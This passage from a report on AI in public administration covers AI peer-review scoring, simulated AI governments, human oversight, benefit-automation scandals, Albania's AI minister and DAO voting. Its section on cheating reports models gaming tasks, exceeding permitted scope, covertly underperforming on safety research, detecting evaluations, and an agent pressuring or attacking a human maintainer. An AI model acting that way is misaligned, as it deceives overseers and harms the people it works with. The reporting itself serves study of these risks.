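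*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) follows one paper through a similar process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper 3 out of 10, which meant rejection, then 6 after edits to the presentation that left the data, methods and results unchanged. The first review praised the work for addressing a "genuine gap", and the second called the gap "fundamental", repeating the paper's new description of itself. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that a single AI rewrite could raise scores, and that authors who used one would not break any conference rule. Another experiment, cited in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), found that rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

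Human reviewers also like clear writing, but applicants can't practise on them. Even a half-point gain would matter a lot if a fund received many similar applications and used a strict cutoff score.

The city's own wording also affects the result. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing only the template for an AI judge's instructions could alter its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. The order of the options can matter too, as it did for the models that predicted Brazilian voters' choices. A city could have the AI judge each bid several times with varied wording and leave the decision to a person if the answer changed, as a voting agent could do with proposals. This would catch unstable verdicts but would miss a trick that worked every time.

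### Simulated governments

Other researchers have put language models in charge of invented societies. One common setting is a lake that several agents share. Suppose five agents start with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, and they empty the lake that month.

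In one such simulation, agents elect a leader who can set the agenda and urge restraint, but each agent still decides how much to catch. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) instead lets agents write laws as computer code and vote on them, and the simulation enforces any law that passes. A law can limit the catch or exile one of the agents voting on it. This is a better test of AI-led government than earlier simulations in which agents held elections or passed rules that had no effect, because the agents are bound by the laws they pass.

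*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) simulates something closer to a state, with language models acting as institutions such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament. The researchers test several models under three simplified systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differ in how much power the executive has and who oversees it. A separate program works out the consequences of each action but never suggests anything corrupt, so any corruption has to come from the models. In *Law in Silico* (2025), the researchers instead set the probability that corruption will change a court's judgment, so their design can show how a society responds to corrupt courts but not whether an AI judge would become corrupt.

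Running several models under the same institutions helps to show whether bad government comes from the model or from the institutions. If a model abused its power only when nobody oversaw the executive, a better constitution might solve the problem. If it did so under every system, the city would need a different model. This comparison would be very hard to make with real countries, because they differ in many other ways.

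Little of this carries over to real institutions, however. Nobody is harmed when a simulated treasury loses all its money, no lobbyist has spent a year looking for its weaknesses, and the models have probably read about overfished lakes in their training data. When one model plays both parliament and the treasury, it is likely to miss in one role the mistakes it makes in the other. Another model often decides what effects a policy has, so the policy may succeed only because it sounds sensible. Failure would be somewhat more informative, since agents that can't manage a simulated lake are unlikely to manage a country, but an odd design can also cause failure, as Hall accepted about his students' legislature.

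### Cheating by current models

A system in office also has to do its work honestly when nobody is attacking it. AI developers use the term reward hacking for cases in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan's tracker measured this in 25 scenarios. As TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica reported, the rates varied enormously:

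| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. Suppose a benefits office handles 250,000 cases a year, and one in fifty gives the AI a chance to take a forbidden shortcut, such as recording that it has checked a document when it hasn't. At these rates, the model with the lowest cheating rate would cheat 40 times a year and the model with the highest 3,140 times.

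The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11% of the time. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. OpenAI's lead in Gray Swan's scenarios evidently doesn't extend to every kind of task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 earlier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% and varied sharply with how developers had trained the models.

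Britain's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. It defined cheating as going beyond a task's permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbade. The Decoder reported that five models cheated at rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, with no clear link to how capable they were. Some models recognised the rules and broke them anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview treated its own exceptions as acceptable. An official who read only the first part of that reasoning might wrongly conclude that the system was following the rules.

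These figures count only what the testers detected. UK AISI used another language model to look for cheating and regards its results as a lower bound, since that model may have missed some cases. NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly warns that its own results are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

Other reports describe behaviour that is more serious or harder to detect. The UK institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2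 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Misconduct of this kind has also occurred outside tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. An official who overruled an AI system would be in a similar position, and the system might know far more about the official than the agent knew about the volunteer.

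### From a test to an office

Suppose a city tests a model on 300 realistic cases and it never cheats. If the model's true rate of cheating were 1%, it would get through all 300 without cheating only about 5% of the time, so the city could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the trial, but a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently. The trial also covers only one version of the model, and the supplier may replace it a month later.

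A high cheating rate is easier to act on than a low one. If a model cheats in half of its tests, a city has good reason not to let it make decisions alone, even though the tests contain more temptations than ordinary office work. But Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

Cheating on a task is also very different from taking over a government. The tests show that one part of Christiano's argument is correct, because current models sometimes seek a good score in ways their developers didn't want. They don't show that this habit would grow into an attempt to take power. For a city choosing a system today, cheating is mainly evidence about weak AI, since a model that falsely reports having checked a document governs badly whether or not it would ever seek power.

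### Do officials catch wrong recommendations?

Governments usually respond to these risks by requiring a person to review what the AI recommends. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can therefore make matters worse by giving governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

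Much of the older evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and checked less when automation was present. But people can also ignore a machine's output. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they began to receive risk scores, then drifted back towards their old habits.

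The most detailed new evidence comes from a trial by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Some worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong. On the 35 questions for which some people saw a wrong suggestion, the proportion of correct answers was as follows:

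| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers answered easy questions correctly on their own but got them wrong when the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. On these figures, a chatbot would have to be right more than about 81% of the time to improve the answers to easy questions, but only about 17% of the time for hard ones. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy, but it suggests that giving staff a mediocre chatbot for routine work they already do well could do harm.

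Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04, which is close to no relationship. They also rejected a lot of good advice. People whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time answered 76% of questions correctly, which was better than the 49% for people working alone but worse than the chatbot would have done by itself.

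The test only partly reflects how officials work. The caseworkers normally advise applicants rather than decide claims, they couldn't look anything up during the test, and more than a third of them failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those people in the main results because caseworkers' attention is often divided in real life too.

Reviewers don't seem to be much better at catching discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether the AI was fair or biased. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Changing the AI had more effect, since the fair version reduced gender bias.

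AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer any question. Those with access to AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. Officials often need to say that a file is incomplete or that a colleague should look at it, so a tool that makes every case seem answerable could remove a useful safeguard.

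Tools that seem helpful may also do little for officials. Magesh and colleagues' system for Colorado suggested what staff should ask claimants and employers when the facts of an unemployment claim were unclear. Staff liked it, and its questions were better than those in the office's old records. But in a randomised trial on past claims, staff without AI did just as well and just as quickly. The system may have made different officials' work more consistent, which has some value for claimants. If the researchers had only compared its questions with old records and surveyed staff satisfaction, they would have reported a clear success.

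Human review sometimes works. *Fault Lines* (2026), based on interviews in the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was badly wrong, and the person she was helping might have received the wrong care if she had not read it carefully. She knew the case well enough to recognise the mistake, which many reviewers don't, and one case can't show how often reviewers catch such errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are for the result, all of which an office can change.

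### What a signature is worth

On the scale of authority, an AI that recommends while an official signs is supposed to leave people in charge. Whether it does can be measured. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Officials catch 80 of those, but they also overturn 98 that were right:

| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 |
| AI's mistakes that officials miss | 120 |
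| New mistakes by officials | 98 |
| AI with official review | 218 |

Here, review makes the results slightly worse, because the officials catch 80 of the AI's mistakes (40%) but overturn 98 of its correct recommendations (1%). This can happen more easily as an AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn. Review could still be worthwhile if the mistakes officials caught were much more serious than the ones they introduced, or if officials were better at noticing manipulation than ordinary errors.

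*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that agencies audit approvals at random and monitor how often officials overrule the system. An official who never overrules it, or who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing them. These checks would catch officials who approve cases without review, but not the problem in the example, where officials overrule the AI 178 times and appear to be doing their job.

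A better test is to plant recommendations that the office knows are wrong, count how many the officials catch, and correct any they miss before anyone is affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including such cases in training. It also says that overruling the system should not harm an official's career. That could easily happen in an office that rewards officials for how many cases they close.

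The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may meet this requirement with little more than a notice. It also warns that they might encourage officials to distrust the system too much, because the Act addresses only excessive trust. Green proposes stricter requirements. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one was appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight worked, and the public would have to review and approve the case.

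An office could also have officials reach their own decision before they see the AI's, so that wrong advice could not influence their first judgement. A second official could then examine the cases where the first official and the AI disagreed. This would be a real check, but it would take at least as much staff time as working without AI, and offices usually buy these systems to save staff time. An office could find the time to do it for every large contract, and perhaps for a random sample of other decisions.

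## Governments that gave decisions to software

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each used software to look for people who had received too much public money, and each pursued tens of thousands of people who owed little or nothing. The Australian and Michigan programs mostly applied rules that people had written, while the Dutch one also used an older kind of machine learning that estimates risk from patterns in past cases. None of them was a language model. Courts and official inquiries have examined all three, so they are some of the best evidence of what can go wrong when a state automates decisions about its citizens.

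### Three benefit scandals

Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, relied on income averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services used averaging to look for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Her tax record shows only the yearly total. Software that spreads this total over 26 fortnights calculates an income of A$1,000 for each, including the 13 when she had no work. If that income would have disqualified her, she will receive a demand for all A$6,500 of her benefits. She then has to prove the debt is wrong, perhaps with payslips from an employer that has since closed.

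The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. By then, tribunals had repeatedly struck down income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal, and that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives a figure of A$1.76 billion, which probably includes debts that people never paid. It adds that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

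In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. New evidence from the inquiry led to a second settlement, which a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total, which includes refunds, is over three times what the scheme wrongly collected.

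Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If no reply came within ten days, the software could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any official reading the file. It also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

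The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015, after nearly two years. It later reviewed almost 63,000 findings from that period. Of about 40,000 that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the two error rates don't show exactly how much their involvement helped, but an error rate of 44% means it was a poor safeguard. The state refunded about $21 million and later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

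The Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit claims for risk and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. From 2013 it used a model that learned from earlier cases, and until 2018 one of the model's factors was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The data protection regulator later ruled that the authority had processed nationality data in a discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million.

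Officials often demanded that accused parents repay the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the compensation alone exceeds a billion euros.

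### Software, law and officials

The software was least to blame in the Australian case. Its arithmetic was correct, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. At two hours a case, 381,000 cases would take one person about 475 working years, so a small team would have dealt with only a few thousand before the first tribunals ruled against the debts. Automation turned a bad rule into a national scandal, but officials chose the rule and kept it after being told that it might be unlawful.

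In the Netherlands, the model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the law and the officials determined what happened to them. If the tax authority had chosen families at random, foreign parents would have faced no more checks than anyone else, but a family caught in a small mistake could still have lost a year's benefit. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it much. Judges share the blame because they upheld the demands for repayment for years.

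The software was more to blame in Michigan, because it made the accusations itself and counted a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. But officials had decided that nobody needed to read the files, and legislators had set penalties that could ruin a person over a small discrepancy.

The three systems also had different degrees of authority. The Dutch model recommended cases to officials. Robodebt's decisions in effect stood unless the claimant objected, and claimants had less time and information than any official. MiDAS's decisions were close to final, since some claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund.

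### What carries over to language models

A language model would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. It could read a letter from the casual worker explaining that she had no job in the second half of the year, which the averaging formula could not take into account. It could also ask a claimant a follow-up question instead of sending a form and waiting for the deadline.

A fixed formula has some advantages over a language model. Text hidden in a payslip can't make it cancel a debt, and a court can work out exactly what it does. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was wrong, it could find and cancel every debt that depended on it. If a language model had weighed each claimant's letters, job history and tax records together, there might have been no single error to search for, and several hundred thousand people might each have needed a separate review.

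More capable software would not have solved the main problem in Australia, which was that officials wanted to recover the money and disregarded warnings. With the same instructions, it might have collected unlawful debts more efficiently. AI designed to obey the law might have refused, but only if its developers had sided with the tribunals rather than the department on averaging. In the Netherlands, AI designed to obey the law would probably have kept demanding full repayment until 2019, because until then the highest administrative court said the law required it.

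Inquiries examine failures and rarely look at software that pays pensions correctly, so they can't show how often automation goes wrong. They also can't test Buterin's warning about strong AI, since no state has yet given such a system broad power. They do show that governments may be slow to end a failing system even when nothing stops them. Ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and the software could not resist, yet the scheme continued for almost three years after the public outcry began.

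### Tools that flag cases for auditors

Software has a better record when it chooses what auditors should examine and a mistake does little harm to an innocent person. The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities and the results of past anti-corruption audits, which the government had assigned by lottery. In their simulations, auditors who followed the model would have found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits. This is an unusually good test because the audited towns were not chosen because of suspicion.

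Brazilian auditors also use a program called Alice, which reads newly published tenders every day and emails them about suspicious ones. An early warning lets them stop a rigged contract before the government has paid for it. By the US Treasury's own count, machine learning helped it recover $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year, though it might have recovered some of that money without the new tool.

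Many claims about procurement software are even weaker. CIN's *Digitalisation for Transparent Public Procurement* quotes an expert who said that a Spanish province had spent €4.5 million on AI and saved far more through greater transparency. The expert did not say how much the province had saved or how anyone had measured the savings.

Suppose a country issues 10,000 tenders a year, 500 of them rigged, and has enough auditors to examine 500. Random checks would find about 25 rigged tenders. A tool that doubled the success rate would find 50, and the honest firms behind the other 450 would lose some time answering questions. The Dutch tax authority's model also only flagged cases for people to check, but its mistakes were so harmful because a flag could expose a family to a ruinous repayment demand over a small error.

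An audit office would still need to check some tenders at random. Firms that rig bids will learn which patterns the tool flags and avoid them, and random checks are the only way to discover what it has begun to miss.

### Albania's AI minister

In late 2023 Albania's government added a virtual assistant to e-Albania, the website through which people use most public services. In January 2025 it relaunched the assistant as Diella, which means "sun", with a voice and the face of a young woman in traditional dress. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Enio Kaso, who led the work, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that people could ask it for a marriage certificate and receive one with a digital seal within seconds.

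On 11 September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, an AI system, his minister for public procurement. 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025) reported his promise to move decisions on tenders gradually from the ministries to Diella. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quoted him as saying that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everyone knows someone, and the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, has often criticised the way it awards contracts.

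Rama's promise implied that AI would make final decisions. Kaso described a more modest plan to use AI to draft the terms of a tender, set the conditions bidders must meet and estimate a maximum price, while responsibility would stay with the person who accepted each suggestion. Rama also said he was not delegating final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). On the scale of authority, this would make Diella a system that recommends.

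An AI that only makes recommendations can still determine who wins a public contract. An official who wants a friend's firm to build a bridge can require bidders to have completed three bridges longer than 200 metres in the past five years, knowing that only the friend's firm has. An AI that drafts those conditions could stop officials from doing this, or it could let whoever controls its instructions do it in every tender at once.

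#### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party went to the Constitutional Court to challenge parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial structure that the constitution doesn't provide for and had ignored the rules on appointing ministers.

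The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The government won, but the court's reasons undercut its claim to have an AI minister. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges found that Diella was a platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not appoint it to the cabinet. They also found that the decrees created no new powers, so the court had nothing of general effect to review. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* emphasises that the court did not declare the appointment constitutional.

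The judges also set conditions for any use of AI in public administration. It needs a clear legal basis, human oversight, and protection against discrimination and cyberattack, and officials must be able to suspend it if there is a risk that someone has tampered with the data. Using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and whoever legally holds a power remains responsible for what the system does. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped after finding that the decrees set no general rules.

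Two judges dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they believed that a minister must be a real person who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that the title could not be excused as a matter of image. The majority's view also leaves a gap because, according to a passage of the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold do not apply to a program. Those rules exist partly to prevent conflicts of interest. If Diella gains influence over contracts, the people who can change its instructions will need similar rules.

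#### The investigation of AKSHI

Within months of the appointment, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors were conducting a criminal investigation into AKSHI. They put its director and deputy director under house arrest. They allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reported that the prosecutors had examined 19 tenders worth up to €59 million in total. Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave* notes that one alleged method was to set unlawful conditions that favoured certain companies. Kaso planned to use AI at this stage of procurement, when tender conditions are set.

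Prosecutors also suspect the group of arranging a kidnapping in August 2025, shortly before Rama announced his AI minister. *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) that men in a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur and put a hood over his head. He said they threatened to kill him unless his company dropped its complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

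No court has convicted any of the accused. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged but not yet indicted them, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of the order. According to an EFE news agency report in ABC Color (2026), there is also no sign that anyone used Diella's own platform for wrongdoing.

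The investigation therefore provides no evidence about whether Diella would choose honest winners, but it shows why the integrity of the people who run an AI matters. If the allegations are true, a group prepared to kidnap a competitor had allies at the top of the agency that controls the system. With an AI in charge of every tender, such a group would no longer need to corrupt officials in many ministries. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse if the institutions that use it lack integrity.

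#### After the first year

Diella's role in procurement was still unclear a year after the appointment. According to ABC Color, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was in development and that staff had just finished drafting its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described Diella to EFE as an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. The face belongs to the actress Anila Bisha, who has sued the government, saying she agreed to represent an online assistant, not a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

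Diella has been more useful in its original job. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports figures from a government video, where the avatar claimed over 3 million interactions with the public and more than 160,000 sealed documents since January 2025. These figures measure use of the service, not the accuracy of its answers, but people can easily check their own certificates.

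The government still intends to use AI in procurement. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn, apparently of 2027. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* explains that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that each business will have a virtual file managed through Diella, so it won't have to collect paperwork for every bid. This should save honest firms a lot of time, but someone who secretly altered one file could damage a company's chances in every tender it entered.

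Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella on a range of procurement procedures. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. He acknowledged that this differed from the government's original description. Manual checks would be an improvement, but their value depends on what the pages contain. A losing bidder can confirm that the winner's price was lower, but would find it much harder to challenge a quality score of 7 out of 10 if the only explanation is text that the same AI wrote after choosing the score.

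Albania has therefore not tested AI-led government. Its experience suggests that a government can announce an AI minister long before deciding what the AI will do, and that the AI's title may attract more attention than its powers. A government could also make its own decisions seem more neutral than they are by presenting routine software as an incorruptible minister.

### Other governments in 2026

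Most governments are using AI in roles with less authority. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is testing a system that reads government decrees before ministers approve them. 24 Канал's *Майбутнє без помилок* describes its output as a table showing who stands to gain from a decree, such as the state, a particular business or an industrial group, and whether the effect on citizens and entrepreneurs is positive, neutral or negative. The ministry eventually wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to receive such a briefing on every bill and cabinet decision. The ministry acknowledges that the system makes mistakes and says that people will always make the final decision.

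This is a summary but also partly a recommendation, because a label such as "negative for citizens" implies that ministers should think again. It could be valuable in a country where powerful businesses try to slip favours into technical documents, but those businesses can also learn to write decrees that the system rates as harmless. A minister with fifty decrees to approve may read only the ones marked negative, and the AI would then effectively decide which decrees received scrutiny. A useful trial would count the hidden favours the system misses as well as those it finds.

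The ministry has also suggested that AI could draft versions of the national budget. Officials might ask for one that produces 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. People would still set the goals, but these three leave out most of what a budget affects, so the AI might meet them by cutting hospital funding. If no budget could meet all three, someone would have to decide which to give up.

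Bulgaria's innovation ministry has set up an informal advisory council of AI systems to supply analyses, scenarios and questions on long-term subjects such as education and the labour market. Its first member is a humanoid robot called Robert. The council summarises and may recommend, but it has no power to decide anything and does not replace the ministry's experts. The ministry contrasts it with Albania's AI minister, describing AI as an adviser that does not govern. The ministry also values an adviser that never tires or lobbies, though the developers who control the models may lobby. Nobody has to act on what the council produces, so the main risk is that a minister cites it to support a decision already made.

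On 29 September 2026 US President Donald Trump launched America.gov, an AI service that answers questions in ordinary language from more than 29,000 official websites. An executive order tells agencies to connect their public services to it, according to Bilal Bin Saqib's opinion article *The state's new operating system* (Geo News, 2026). The administration wants people to be able to use it to apply for benefits such as Social Security from early 2027, and for most passports by the end of that year. Britain opened a similar service, GOV.UK Chat, to the public in May.

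America.gov only summarises, but it can still affect what people receive. If 1% of a million eligible people got a summary wrongly showing that they didn't qualify for a benefit, up to 10,000 people might never apply. No official would have refused them, so there would be no decision to appeal against or record in the statistics. Such errors would be harder to discover than Robodebt's, which produced letters demanding money.

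It is also not entirely clear who controls the answers. According to Bin Saqib, the Associated Press found on launch day that answers to politically sensitive questions changed within moments, and that the service then refused to discuss some subjects it had first answered from federal sources. The change may have been an ordinary correction, but citizens had no way to tell. America.gov runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, so two companies as well as the administration can influence what it tells people. Bin Saqib recommends that governments keep the ability to inspect such systems and change suppliers, and that citizens confirm any important action before AI takes it for them. Confirmation would matter more once the service submits applications as well as explaining them.

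In South Korea, the argument is about a president consulting a chatbot. In October 2026 a journalist asked the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson whether using a chatbot to research a legal point differs from displaying its answer in public to lend authority to a political argument. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that leaders should always show where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. A chatbot makes this difficult, because the sources it lists may not be the ones that produced its answer. People can still check whether those sources support the claim, but this takes time.

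A chatbot that answers a president's question only summarises or recommends, and the president can ignore it. But a president can also use its apparent neutrality to make a contested reading of the constitution look settled. Asking for the arguments in favour of a power will produce a different answer from asking whether the power exists, and the public may see the answer without the question.

Bryson doubts that there is a simple way to monitor whether leaders use AI well. She thinks that the more powerful people are, the more they need others around them who hold them to account. She also warns about espionage when the questions are important, because what a president asks may reveal the government's plans. When she uses AI and the answer isn't obvious, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. Comparing their answers could expose a bias in one of them,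 but models often make the same mistakes, so a president would still need to ask a constitutional lawyer even if all the chatbots agreed.

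## Results from blockchain organisations and forecasting contests

Governments have mostly kept AI in advisory roles, but a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) could give it real power more easily. Software already counts a DAO's votes and pays out its money, so members would only have to let an AI agent use their tokens. DAOs also keep public records, which show how well they work without AI.

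### How many members vote

Participation rates for DAOs range from about 1% to over 60%, mainly because researchers count different things. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counted members as active if they had ever voted or made a proposal on the blockchain, and found that 4.16% were active in the median DAO. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, cite an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues in which participation averaged about 6.3%, and another study in which it fell over time to between 1% and 2%. They contrast these rates with 70% to 80% in ordinary companies, but company figures usually count shares, and fund managers vote many of those for investors who don't see the ballot themselves.

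Participation in DAOs looks much higher when researchers count voting power instead of members. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that about 64% of voting power took part in decisions on the Internet Computer, another blockchain. This measure can be high even when few members vote, since a DAO would get the same figure if three founders held 64% of the tokens and were the only voters.

Cong and colleagues found that "blockvoters", who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal, together controlled 76.2% of the voting power. In 7.54% of the 872 DAOs that Kitzler and colleagues studied, project insiders such as owners and developers had, on average, enough votes to decide alone. Delegation can reduce the share of tokens needed for control. Uniswap, a trading service, requires holders to assign their tokens to a delegate, or to themselves, before the tokens can be used to vote. *Analyzing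 Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found that holders had assigned only about 30% of the tokens in circulation, so anyone with just over 15% could win every vote.

### Attention and wealth

If an agent voted for every member, unused tokens would count, but the same people would own them. Suppose ten large holders always vote, while the owners of only 5% of the remaining tokens do:

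| Tokens the ten own | Their share of votes now | Their share if agents vote for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 20% |
| 40% | 93% | 40% |
| 60% | 97% | 60% |

The ten control all three DAOs today. With AI agents, they would lose their majority where they own 20% or 40% of the tokens, but keep it where they own 60%. Cong and colleagues' figure of 76.2% is a share of votes cast, not of tokens owned, so it can't show how much of the concentration AI could remove.

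Some of it clearly comes from a lack of attention. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) explains that large holders vote more because the effort is small compared with their influence. Agents would reduce that effort for everyone else. Some evidence also suggests that members would prefer an agent to a human delegate. House of Stake, which governs economic policy for the NEAR blockchain, reported that by March 2026 only 139 of the 425 accounts that had locked up tokens to vote had delegated them to another account. Members locked up more tokens when there was a proposal to vote on, and some delegates gained substantial power although they hardly voted. But people who lock up tokens are probably more interested in governance than most holders.

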